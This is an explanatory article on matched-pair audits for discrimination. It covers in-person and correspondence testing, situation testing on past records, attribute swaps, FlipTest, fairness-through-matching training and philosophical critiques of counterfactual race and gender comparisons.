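# Matched-pair fairness audits: comparing individuals who differ only in race, gender or another protected attribute

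## What is a matched-pair audit, and what question does it answer?

A matched-pair audit checks decisions about people for discrimination. The auditor takes one person's case, finds or constructs a similar case for someone who differs in race, sex or another legally protected attribute, and compares the outcomes. Civil-rights groups and social scientists began doing these audits in person in the 1950s, testing restaurants and housing brokers. Computer scientists now do them with databases of past decisions and with the statistical models that make or guide many decisions.

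Suppose Anna and Peter each ask the same bank for a $15,000 loan. Each earns $52,000 a year, owes $9,000 elsewhere and has paid every bill on time for six years. The bank approves Peter and refuses Anna. Sex is a *protected attribute*, which means the law forbids treating someone less favourably because of it. The two applications form a *matched pair* because they differ in the applicant's sex but match on every feature the auditor judges relevant to the loan. Anna is the *complainant*, the person whose treatment the auditor is examining, whether or not she has complained. Peter is her *comparator*. The pair is *discordant* because the bank decided the two cases differently.

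The audit tests whether the bank would have treated Anna differently had she been a man. Nobody can observe this directly because Anna applied once, as a woman, so the audit uses Peter to stand in for the man she would have been. But the bank may have treated them differently for reasons other than gender. Anna may have changed jobs last month and the bank knew it, or two loan officers may have handled the files, one of them stricter with everybody. The audit also doesn't test whether the bank's decisions were reasonable. If the bank had refused both applicants for the same silly reason, the audit would correctly find no difference.

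### Four kinds of pair

The oldest way to get a matched pair is to use human testers. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces the method to a New York civil-rights committee that tested restaurants as early as 1950 and housing brokers from 1953. A Black tester or couple asked a broker for a type of apartment, and after they left, a white tester made the same request. The committee visited 27 firms that winter and found discrimination at 22. British researchers were testing housing by 1967, and in 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran a national study with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas, according to *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015). Journalists also use the method. *Testing the Market*, a CUNY teaching case, describes a three-year undercover paired-testing investigation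 that the newspaper Newsday published in 2019.

In a modern housing test, the organisers draw advertisements at random and choose testers with no unusual traits that might affect their treatment. They assign both members of a pair an income and a household that suit the advertised home; in the US national studies, the minority tester always got a slightly higher income. The two visit separately, usually in random order, and each fills in a report without talking to the other. Oh and Yinger report that in the 2012 national study, the share of tests in which agents showed the White homebuyer more houses was 9 percentage points higher than the share in which they showed the Black homebuyer more.

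In their 2004 paper *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan list weaknesses of audits that use testers. The first is that two testers remain different people, however well briefed. The second is that testers usually know what the study is about and may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the expected result. Testers are also expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can largely determine the findings.

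Applications from fictitious people avoid most of this. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, dates the first such "correspondence audit" to Britain in 1969, when two researchers sent 256 applications for 128 white-collar jobs. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and the researchers randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one of each pair. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those that people in Chicago did not readily associate with the expected race. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, compared with 6.45 per cent for those with African-American-sounding names.

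Because the names were assigned at random, they caused the gap. A later section covers the harder question of whether a name conveys only race. About 88 per cent of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody, while 8.4 per cent favoured the White names and 3.5 per cent favoured the African-American ones. Since discordant pairs ran in both directions, an auditor could have learned little from a single one.

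Audits that use testers or fictitious letters need a decision-maker who deals with strangers, as landlords and employers do. Nobody can send an invented prisoner before a parole board, for example. These audits can also examine only the decisions they prompt, not decisions already made.

To audit decisions already made, the computer scientists Binh Thanh Luong, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini proposed in 2011 that auditors look for comparators in the records. For each complainant, software finds the most similar past cases inside and outside the protected group and compares the decisions they received. They called this *situation testing*, after the legal tests that use pairs of people. Peter is then a real customer whose application the bank approved. The auditor needs records of the decision, the protected attribute and the facts that bore on the decision, and the usual problem is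 that some of those facts are missing. As Bertrand and Mullainathan observe of survey data, researchers know far less about applicants than employers do, so two workers who look alike to a researcher may look quite different to the person hiring.

If a model makes the decision, the auditor can submit Anna's own application twice, once marked female and once marked male, which is impossible with a loan officer. This test, called an *attribute swap*, requires only the ability to give the model inputs and read its outputs, and it guarantees that the two inputs are otherwise identical. The result can mislead, because a model that never receives the applicant's sex will return the same answer both times even if it relies heavily on features correlated with sex.

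If Anna were a man, her salary might also be different. A *counterfactual counterpart* is an estimated version of the complainant as a member of the other group, with the features that depend on group membership adjusted too. Suppose the auditor concludes that being a woman has cost Anna $4,000 a year in pay. Her counterpart then earns $56,000, and the bank might approve him while refusing a man who earns $52,000. To construct this counterpart, the auditor needs a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about which features the attribute influences and by how much. According to *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), such a model allows a rigorous definition of counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person and their counterfactual self receive the same treatment. Two auditors with different causal models will construct different counterparts for Anna, and the bank's files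 alone may not show which is right.

### Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals

A bank accused of discrimination might reply that it approves 60 per cent of the women who apply and 60 per cent of the men. This is a claim of *group fairness*, which means that some statistic is equal across groups. Anna's complaint is about *individual fairness*, which means that similar individuals are treated similarly. Equal approval rates do not show whether the bank treated her as it treated similar applicants.

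*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) makes the best-known argument for distinguishing equal group rates from fair treatment of individuals. It describes several ways an institution can equalise its rates and still treat individuals badly. For example, a firm under pressure to interview enough minority candidates can meet the number without trying to invite the strongest ones, who might win the job. Its interview rates are then equal, but a good minority candidate is passed over while a similar white candidate gets an interview. A firm that does this on purpose can later point to how poorly its minority interviewees performed.

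In place of equal rates the paper sets a condition on every pair of people. Write *x* and *y* for two applicants and *M* for the decision procedure, so that *Mx* stands for the chances of each outcome that the procedure gives to *x*. The procedure is fair if, for every *x* and *y*,

*D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

The right side is the distance between the two people for the purpose of this decision, and the left side is the distance between their outcomes. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, the simplest *D* is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. If Anna and Peter are 0.05 apart and the bank gives Peter an 80 per cent chance of approval, it must give Anna at least 75 per cent.

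The condition is stated in terms of probabilities because a fixed yes-or-no rule can hardly satisfy it. Any cut-off gives opposite outcomes to nearly identical people just above and just below it. Someone auditing past decisions normally sees only the yes or no, not the probability behind it, so an apparent breach within one pair may be due to chance even when the procedure satisfies the condition.

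The condition is also easy to satisfy in a useless way, by giving every applicant the same chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the bank choose, from all the procedures that satisfy the condition, the one that best serves its interests. They show that standard optimisation methods can find this procedure.

### Who counts as similar

The result depends on how *d* is defined. If it covers only income, debt and payment history, Anna and Peter are at distance zero, and the bank must give them exactly the same chance. Now suppose it also includes years of unbroken employment, and Anna spent two of the last six years at home with a child. The distance might rise to 0.4, and the bank may then give Peter an 80 per cent chance and Anna 40 per cent and still comply, although the same decisions would have broken the rule under the first definition. Postcodes raise the same difficulty. *Data Quality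 in Edge Machine Learning* points out that they can closely track ethnicity, so in a segregated city, applicants of different ethnic groups will seldom count as similar under a measure that includes postcodes.

Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to a measure of how similar two people are one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagine a regulator imposing the measure or a civil-rights organisation proposing it, in public and open to revision. They also allow for deliberately adjusting it, which means it can reflect a view about what people deserve. For example, if one group has had worse schooling, an admissions office might treat that group's strongest applicants as similar to the other group's strongest, whatever the gap in their test scores.

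Later writers have mostly questioned the same thing, the measure of similarity. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks where the measure should come from and mentions one proposal, to consult a human arbiter. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) says that what counts as similar in one context may not in another, and objects that the condition gives no guidance when two people are not alike. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) says that in many realistic settings the right measure will not be a simple function of the features that the model receives. This is a problem for anyone matching on the columns of a database, because two rows can agree in every column and still describe people whom a well-informed judge would tell apart.

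Treating similar individuals alike need not produce equal rates across groups, even when everyone accepts the measure of similarity. An example from Dwork and colleagues shows this, here with a population of 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority. The measure sorts people by creditworthiness into two clusters that are far apart, with similar people in each. The weaker cluster holds 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority, and the stronger holds everyone else. A lender offers good terms to everyone in the stronger cluster and poor terms to everyone in the weaker one. Similar people are treated identically, yet 90 per cent of the majority get good terms and only 10 per cent of the minority do. A matched-pair audit that used this measure would find nothing wrong with the lender. Deciding whether something is wrong would require examining the credit scores or the history that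 produced them.

### Two kinds of discrimination in law

US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than another without adequate justification.

Matched pairs test most directly for disparate treatment. Suppose the bank refuses everyone who works part-time, and more women than men work part-time. An auditor who matches on working hours will compare Anna with a Peter who also works part-time, find that the bank refused both, and record no discordant pair. If the auditor doesn't match on hours, many pairs will be discordant, and the auditor may mistake the rule's disparate impact for disparate treatment.

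The second idea, disparate impact, has lately lost ground in US lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, removed it from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's guide, said it was unclear whether courts would agree with the Bureau's reading of the Act. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warned creditors against dropping disparate impact analysis altogether, since they could still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and state law.

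## How are similar people found in existing records?

Suppose Anna's bank has kept several thousand past applications. Situation testing, the 2011 method of Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, searches them for women and men like her. It uses a group of women and a group of men, rather than comparing Anna with Peter alone, because a single pair is weak evidence.

### The nearest-neighbour method

The auditor first chooses the features on which people must be alike. These should be facts that the law allows the bank to consider and that bear on the loan, such as income, debts and payment history. The auditor leaves out sex, which defines the two groups, and the loan decision, which is the outcome to be compared. Lenders (2024) observes in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* that it is not trivial to say which other attributes are relevant to a decision. The matching method does not settle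 this, and an auditor who includes part-time work has already accepted it as a reason for refusing a loan.

Next the auditor needs a distance between any two people. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, restate the method with Gower's distance. For a number such as income, the software divides the difference between the two people by the gap between the highest and lowest values in the file, which gives a result between 0 and 1. For a category such as loan purpose, it records 0 if the two people match and 1 if they don't. It then averages these results over all the features. Suppose incomes in the file run from $20,000 to $120,000, and two men, Tom and Victor, applied for the same amount as Anna.

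| Feature | Anna | Tom | Anna to Tom | Victor | Anna to Victor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $52,000 | $52,000 | 0 | $112,000 | 0.60 |
| Other debt | $9,000 | $9,000 | 0 | $9,000 | 0 |
| Years of prompt payment | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Purpose of loan | Car | Home repairs | 1 | Car | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | | 0.15 |

Tom's finances are identical to Anna's and Victor earns more than twice as much as she does, yet Victor counts as closer to her because a mismatch in one category adds as much distance as the gap between the lowest and highest incomes. Adding one customer who earns $2 million to the file would widen that gap and shrink the income distance between Anna and Victor from 0.60 to 0.03.

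Using this distance, the software ranks the other women by how far they are from Anna and keeps the nearest *k*, then does the same with the men. The women are her *protected neighbours* and the men her *comparison neighbours* (some papers call them the control group and the test group, respectively). The auditor subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's. A positive gap means that the bank refused women like Anna more often than men like Anna. Her own refusal isn't counted, so the gap would be the same had the bank approved her.

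Alvarez and Ruggieri change one step, and look for the men who most resemble Anna's counterfactual counterpart instead of Anna herself.

### How many neighbours are enough?

Say the auditor sets *k* at 16, and the bank refused 10 of the 16 women and 6 of the 16 men. The rates are 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, a gap of 25 points. But two or three decisions that went the other way for some unrelated reason would change the gap a good deal, so the auditor needs a margin of error. Write *p*₁ for the refusal rate among the protected neighbours and *p*₂ for the rate among the comparison neighbours. The margin is

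*w* = 1.645 × √( [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *k* ).

The part under the root estimates the variance of the difference between two proportions. The number 1.645 gives 95 per cent confidence when the auditor tests only whether the women fared worse. Here *w* is about 28 points. The true gap could therefore be zero, or even favour the women by up to 3 points, so the auditor has not shown that the women fared worse.

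If *k* is 64 and the refusal rates stay the same, there are 40 refusals against 24. The margin halves to about 14 points, the lower limit rises to 11, and chance no longer looks like a good explanation. But the 48 women and 48 men added resemble Anna less than the first 16 of each did. If income were the only feature, and customers were evenly spread along it, the auditor would have to search four times as far up and down the income scale. The neighbours' incomes would range from $40,000 to $64,000, instead of from $49,000 to $55,000, and the bank may have had good reasons to treat some of those people differently from Anna.

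Small changes in *k* can change the verdict. With 24 neighbours on each side and 15 refusals against 9, the gap is again 25 points but the margin is 23, so the gap just exceeds it. An auditor who tries several values can pick the one that gives the answer they wanted, so it is safer to fix *k* in advance. Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest setting it from legal requirements or from a power analysis, which calculates how many cases a test needs to detect a gap of a given size. They also let the auditor set a tolerated gap. This is usually zero, but a court might accept differences of up to 10 points, and Anna's result with 64 neighbours would still hold, narrowly, at that level.

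The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If the bank refused all four of the nearest women and none of the four nearest men, both terms under the root are zero, so the margin is zero, even though eight decisions are too few to be certain. Alvarez and Ruggieri point to exact methods for small samples. Iritie and Lenders, in *From Laws to Algorithms*, use the two-group test only if each group contains at least five approvals and five refusals. Otherwise they test a single proportion, and if the numbers are too small for that test, they give the person no score.

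The margin is also harder to interpret than it looks from the formula. Alvarez and Ruggieri compare the neighbours to repeated coin tosses. The auditor can't make Anna apply to the same bank 16 times, so 16 similar applicants stand in for the repetitions. This makes sense for loan officers, whose decisions vary from day to day, but a model returns the same answer to the same input every time, so there is no random variation to measure. Alvarez and Ruggieri respond that one person's result might still be an exception, and the neighbours show whether it belongs to a pattern.

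An auditor who ignores the margin and flags every gap of at least 10 points will accuse the bank too readily. With 16 neighbours on each side, two extra refusals among the women make a gap of 12.5 points, well inside the 28-point margin in Anna's case. A much larger *k* isn't a good solution when the file is small. With 1,000 records, 64 neighbours on each side would include 128 people, more than an eighth of the file.

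When individual cases are weak evidence, an auditor can look for what they have in common. Lenders describes how Luong and colleagues labelled the people who showed signs of discrimination, then derived rules that distinguished them from everyone else. An auditor can check a rule such as "divorced women who want to borrow for a car" against many more records than any one woman's neighbours provide.

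### Choosing what counts as close

Tom and Victor got their odd ranking because Gower's distance gives every feature the same weight. An auditor can avoid weights by matching exactly, so that Anna is compared only with people who have her value on every feature. Nobody can then object that her matches differed from her on the features in the file. But Anna may have no exact matches. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of applicant, so a file of 1,000 people can't include one of each. Amounts of money also have to be grouped into bands before anyone matches.

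Exact matching tends to use very few features. Iritie and Lenders discuss conditional demographic parity, a standard that some legal scholars favour for European courts. Its simple form compares approval rates among people who share one relevant characteristic, such as the same income band, treating everyone in the band as alike. A later version groups people into clusters based on several features. Iritie and Lenders object that this version weights the features equally and gives no guidance on how many clusters to make.

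In *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016) match people on one number instead of many features. This number, the *propensity score*, is the estimated chance that a person with given characteristics belongs to the protected group. The auditor fits a model that predicts sex from income, debts and the other features, then compares women and men with equal scores. If the model estimates a 70 per cent chance that Anna's application came from a woman, the auditor compares her with men whose applications also score 70 per cent.

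If the model is right, women and men with equal propensity scores have, as groups, the same mix of incomes, debts and payment histories, so those features can't explain a difference in their refusal rates. But the two people in a single pair can be quite different. Suppose the women in the file tend to have lower pay and shorter hours. A woman with low pay and full-time hours may then have the same score as a man with high pay and part-time hours, and the bank could have good reasons for treating them differently. Propensity scores are therefore better for testing whether the bank discriminates on average than whether it discriminated against a particular applicant.

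For individual cases, it is more natural to keep the distance and improve its weights. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) uses a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram of which features influence which others, with probabilities attached. The network is used to estimate how strongly each feature affects the decision, and features with larger effects get more weight in the distance. If payment history matters most to the bank, a difference in payment history puts two applicants further apart than a difference in the purpose of the loan. Tom would then move closer to Anna.

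Lenders accepts the idea but doubts that auditors can often carry it out, because experts can't always supply a network and the algorithms that learn one from data don't always give accurate or stable results. In one project, other researchers asked annotators to rate how likely each of 200 applicants was to deserve a favourable decision, then inferred from the ratings which features mattered. Lenders thinks this method is slow and open to the annotators' prejudices.

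Lenders and Toon Calders proposed in 2021 to learn the weights from the decisions themselves. Their procedure looks for weights that put people who received the same decision close together and people who received different decisions far apart. It makes these comparisons only among women and only among men, never across the two groups. For each feature, let *A* be the average squared difference between people with the same decision, and *B* the average squared difference between people with different decisions, with the women's and the men's averages added together in both cases. The procedure minimises the sum over all features of

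*w*(*A* − *B*) + λ*w*²,

where *w* is the feature's weight and λ is a constant that keeps the weights from growing without limit. If weights can't be negative, the best choice is *w* = (*B* − *A*)/2λ when *B* is larger than *A*, and zero otherwise. So if income has *A* = 0.05 and *B* = 0.09 and the length of somebody's surname has 0.20 for both, income gets a positive weight and surnames get none.

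Calculating weights within each group matters most for what Iritie and Lenders call *redlining attributes*, features linked to the decision mainly through the protected attribute. For example, a bank might refuse Black applicants more often in a city where most of them live in the same district. Postcode would then predict refusal across all applicants, but not among Black applicants alone or white applicants alone. It would therefore receive no weight, and applicants with identical finances could be matched even if they lived in different districts.

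In Lenders's tests on simulated and real data, the learned distance improved on earlier versions of situation testing, especially when the records contained irrelevant attributes. But because the distance is learned from the decisions under audit, it has a weakness that more data won't fix. If the bank marks down both men and women for career breaks, career breaks get a large weight, and a woman who took one is compared with the few men who did the same. The weights show which attributes matter in the bank's decisions, but someone still has to decide whether the bank was entitled to use them.

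Lenders and Calders also simplified the score. For each refused woman, they calculated the share of the men most like her whom the bank approved. Anna's score would be 62.5 per cent, whatever happened to the women most like her. Iritie and Lenders include the women again, because a bank that refuses similar men and women at the same rate has shown no sign of unfairness. They also check whether an approved man was favoured over women like him.

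### People with no close match

A search for the nearest 16 men always returns 16 men, however different they are from the person being matched. This becomes a serious problem as the number of features grows. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, customers are spread evenly, and the auditor wants the 1 per cent of them nearest to the middle. With one feature, those customers fit in a window 0.01 wide. With two features the window must be 0.1 wide on each, and with ten it must be 0.63 wide. An auditor who matches on ten features to make the comparison stricter therefore gets neighbours who may differ from one another by more than half the range on any feature. Real features overlap (people with high incomes tend to have larger savings), which reduces the problem, but each added feature still moves neighbours further apart.

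Distant matches also bias the comparison in a particular direction. If few men in the file earn as little as Anna, her 16 nearest women may earn $52,000 on average and her 16 nearest men $58,000. Part of the gap in refusals then reflects the $6,000 difference in income. The margin of error doesn't account for this bias because it covers only chance. The auditor can check for it by comparing the average features of the two groups before looking at any decisions.

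A maximum allowed distance excludes the most distant matches. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention one as an optional addition to a fixed *k*. Iritie and Lenders drop *k* and count everyone within the limit. This also avoids an arbitrary choice among ties, such as when 30 applicants have identical records but different decisions and a search for the nearest 16 can include only some of them. To set the limit, Iritie and Lenders measure how far each person is from their single nearest neighbour, take the upper quartile of those distances, and add 1.5 times the difference between the upper and lower quartiles. If the quartiles were 0.02 and 0.06, the limit would be 0.06 + 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, and neither Tom nor Victor would count as similar to Anna.

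Anyone with no neighbour from the other group within the limit gets no score. Iritie and Lenders report the share of people who do get one, and note that a human auditor can still look for other kinds of evidence in the remaining cases. The share matters because people drop out where the two groups overlap least. If almost no men in the file work part-time and the auditor matches on hours, most of the part-time women will go unscored, and the audit will miss any bad treatment of them by the bank.

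### Pairing two whole groups

All these methods search separately for each complainant, so the same man can serve as a neighbour to dozens of women while other men are never used. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) instead pairs the two groups as wholes, using *optimal transport*, a branch of mathematics about turning one distribution into another with the least total change. When the groups are equal in size, each woman is paired with a different man, every man is used, and the total difference between paired people is as small as possible. Similarity matters because a difference in treatment means little unless the two people are alike. For example, an employer's preference for a man with 20 years of relevant experience over a woman with none would not suggest discrimination.

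Optimal transport may pair people differently from a nearest-neighbour search. Suppose three women earn $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and three men earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. A neighbour search pairs the woman on $40,000 with the man on $40,000. Black and colleagues minimise the total squared distance, so their method pairs each woman with the man who earns $10,000 more, for a total of 300 (in squared thousands of dollars). Keeping the two exact matches would leave the woman on $30,000 with the man on $60,000, for a total of 900.

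A model that approves everyone who earns at least $45,000 would refuse the woman on $40,000 and approve her counterpart on $50,000. This puts her in the *flipset*, the people whose predicted outcome differs from their matched counterpart's. Black and colleagues divide the flipset into a positive part, here the women the model approves while refusing their counterparts, and a negative part, the women it refuses while approving their counterparts. The two parts can be the same size when a model approves both groups at the same rate.

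A neighbour search would have found nothing wrong, because the model refuses both people on $40,000. The woman's outcome flips only because the men as a group earn more. Whether that should count against the model depends on whether income is an acceptable reason for the decision. Black and colleagues tested this with two simulated groups of 10,000, one of which tended to have more prior arrests, and a model that marked people with more arrests as high risk. Their method put 2,572 people in the positive flipset and nobody in the negative one. FairTest, an older tool that looks for discrimination in subgroups, found an association between group and outcome overall, but a weaker one in every subgroup it examined, because it was comparing people with similar numbers of arrests. Black and colleagues accept that comparing people with similar records makes sense if arrests are a strong indicator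 of risk, but they recommend their method for features whose use is hard to justify.

Exact optimal transport is slow for large groups, gives no partner to anyone outside the sample, and is unstable across samples. Black and colleagues paired two samples of 500 drawn from the same distribution, repeated this with 100 fresh draws, and tracked which partner one fixed point received. The partner varied far more under the exact method than under an approximate one. As they added features, the exact method also tended to give an unusual point a more average partner.

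FlipTest uses a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One turns each woman's record into a man's, and the other tries to tell these invented men from real ones. A penalty on the distance between each woman and her counterpart keeps the two records similar. The audit then looks for flips, where the model decides differently for a person and their counterpart. Some flips may come from errors in the mapping, so the paper also maps one sample onto another from the same distribution and tests a deliberately erratic model. A perfect mapping would produce no flips in the long run, but here 167 people flipped in one direction and 148 in the other, each about 3 per cent of the data. Because the counterparts are invented, the auditor must be able to run the model on them, so a file of loan officers' past decisions isn't enough.

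The last step is to produce what Black and colleagues call a transparency report. For each feature, the software averages the difference between the people in one part of the flipset and their counterparts. It also averages the sign of the difference, which shows how consistently the difference is in the same direction. The report lists the features with the largest averages first. In the income example, the flipset has one member, and the report would show that she earns $10,000 less than her counterpart.

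*FlipTest* includes a trial of the whole procedure on Chicago police data, using a model with a deliberate fault. The model predicted involvement in violent crime from only age and number of narcotics arrests. The researchers chose narcotics arrests because these were correlated with race and arguably a poor guide to violence. The model marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts whom it marked as low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it marked as low risk, only 4 had high-risk white counterparts. The procedure's report ranked narcotics arrests first, correctly identifying the fault.

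This was an easy test, because the model used only two of the eight features in the data. The report measures how people differ from their counterparts, not how the model works, so a feature the model doesn't use can rank high if it correlates with one the model does use. Not everyone in the flipset is a victim of discrimination. Black and colleagues say that a business necessity may justify the difference, and they treat the flipset as a starting point for investigation.

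### Training a model on matched pairs

Somebody who can pair up two groups to test a model can also use the pairs to build one. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Through Matching*, choose a pairing first and then train the model with a penalty for giving two partners different scores. If *f* is the model's score and *T*(*x*) is the partner of person *x*, the penalty is the average of

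|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*T*(*x*))|

over one group. They call this quantity *matched demographic parity*. When it is small, the two groups' average scores must be close, because the difference between two averages can't exceed the average difference between partners.

The proof works for any pairing, even if the people paired are not similar. A bank could pair its richest women with its poorest men, train the model to score each pair alike, and finish with equal average scores for women and men. Kim and colleagues also prove the reverse, that every model giving two groups the same distribution of scores must score the members of some pairing alike. Two models with equal approval rates can therefore differ completely in which women they treat like which men, and comparing approval rates won't show the difference.

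They mainly recommend the pairing with the smallest total difference between partners, as in FlipTest. They show that the closer partners are, the tighter the limit on how unfair the model can be within a subset of people, such as those over 60. Similar partners usually fall in the same subset, so a model that treats partners alike can't easily favour young women to make up for its treatment of old ones. In training, the software draws small random batches of equal size from the two groups, finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total difference within each batch, and adds the penalty for those pairs.

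*Fairness Through Matching* compares a matched model with three established ways of equalising groups, on four standard data sets. In the Dutch data, with all the models held to a similar overall gap between women and men, the gap among married people was 20 percentage points for the matched model and between 24 and 37 for the others. Among unmarried people, one of the others had a slightly smaller gap. The researchers also changed the recorded sex or other protected attribute and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. In the Adult data, which are US census records, the prediction stayed the same 93.5 per cent of the time for the matched model and 91.5 per cent for the best of the others, at almost the same accuracy. On the Bank data set, one of the simpler methods did better than the matched model, by 97.8 to 97.2 per cent, although the researchers describe the matched model's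 improvement as consistent.

Matching on features alone can reduce accuracy somewhat, so Kim and colleagues also tried adding the recorded outcome to the distance, which makes people with the same outcome more likely to become partners. In one comparison on the Adult data, accuracy rose from 80.6 to 81.0 per cent. Among people whose recorded outcome was favourable, the gap between the groups in the rate of favourable predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.3 percentage points. But the partners were less alike in other respects, and Kim and colleagues prefer matching on features alone unless its accuracy is poor. Adding the outcome also calls for caution when the recorded outcomes are human decisions, because a woman whom the bank wrongly refused would tend to get a partner whom it rightly refused, and the model would learn to treat the two alike.

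## Can two people differ only in race or gender?

The matching methods described so far mostly assume that an auditor can hold Anna's income, debts and payment history fixed and change only her sex. The legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that nobody can do this, even in imagination, because race and gender can't be separated from the rest of a person's life. Partly in response, some computer scientists have built comparators whose incomes and savings change along with their sex.

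### The objection

The title of Kohler-Hausmann's paper refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and goes around New York. He gets a free newspaper in a shop, and a banker lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the make-up changes only a sign of race, and that race itself is something much larger. If so, the sketch is not the ideal matched pair it looks like, even though the same man plays both parts.

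She starts from the view, now common among social scientists, that racial categories come from history, not biology. Slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation produced them, and skin colour is one of the signs people use to sort each other into them. She thinks anyone who sees discrimination as a special kind of wrong must accept a view like this. If race were only pigment, turning someone away because of it would be like rejecting them for having freckles, which is irrational and unkind but wouldn't justify a constitutional amendment.

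Kohler-Hausmann's next premise is that a category of this kind shapes the facts on which auditors match. She mentions medical care before birth, where people live and what schooling they get. Had Murphy been white from birth, much else about him would have been different too, so no real person is Murphy with only his race changed, not even a white man with the same education, address and way of speaking.

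An employer may interpret the same facts differently depending on an applicant's race or gender. Suppose an auditor gives a Black and a white applicant the same high-school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left the schools in many Black neighbourhoods worse on average, and an employer who knows this may discount the Black applicant's diploma. The auditor could instead say that both applicants attended a well-known white school, but then the employer may wonder how the Black applicant got in. Clothing raises the same problem, because few employers would regard a man and a woman in identical skirts as dressed alike.

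Kohler-Hausmann concludes that a matched-pair comparison leaves out part of what it should measure. If Anna earns less because she is a woman, an auditor who matches her with a man on the same pay has excluded that disadvantage before examining any decisions.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a stronger claim, which they illustrate with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to departments with few places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a diagram with two routes from sex to admission, one direct and one through the choice of department, and treats the direct route as intentional discrimination. An analyst measures the direct route by holding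 the department fixed and changing the applicant's sex.

The calculation requires *modularity*, meaning that each arrow in the diagram can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people think of it as a male subject. They consider these facts part of what being a man or a woman currently means, rather than effects of sex, much as the Pope is part of what Catholicism is. Asking how employers would treat Catholics if Catholicism had no Pope, Mass or resurrection would be asking about another religion. Likewise, if as many women as men applied to study mathematics, sex would mean something different and admissions officers might react to it differently, so a calculation about that situation is a poor guide to whether Berkeley actually discriminated.

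*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reviews philosophy and social science and comes to a similar view. It concludes that race and gender often can't be changed, even hypothetically, so there is no sound way to judge whether a claim about the results of such a change is true.

The argument seems strongest against hypotheticals about a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can reject the Pope's infallibility without changing Catholicism. By the same reasoning, an auditor who changes the name on one résumé does not change the social meaning of race, and the employer who reads it still reacts to race as it is now.

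Kohler-Hausmann also accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade people because most of us already agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race. Without that moral judgment, she argues, a difference in outcomes isn't enough to show discrimination. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert calculated that an Asian-American man with a 25 per cent chance of admission would have had more than a 36 per cent chance if treated as white, and more than 95 per cent if treated as African-American. She points out that people could accept these figures and still disagree about whether they reveal a wrong.

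### Changing what the decision-maker sees

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, focus on how other people perceive an applicant's traits rather than on the traits themselves. When Anna applies for a loan, an auditor can't change her sex but can change what the loan officer believes it to be. The experiment starts when the officer forms that belief. The auditor may hold Anna's income and schooling fixed because they came earlier. The auditor shouldn't match on anything that comes later, because it may already reflect the officer's reaction.

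Kohler-Hausmann describes a federal case against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina. The government's expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms, and the judge objected that the analysis ignored, among other things, how drivers behaved towards the police. But deputies record behaviour after seeing the driver, and a deputy who sees that a driver is Latino may be quicker to record that driver as hostile. Matching drivers on recorded behaviour could then hide the bias the expert was looking for.

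Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that much in this reply depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". The reply also works only if there is a time before the decision-maker knows the person's race. There is no such time for police commanders who decide where to send patrols, because they always know who lives in each neighbourhood.

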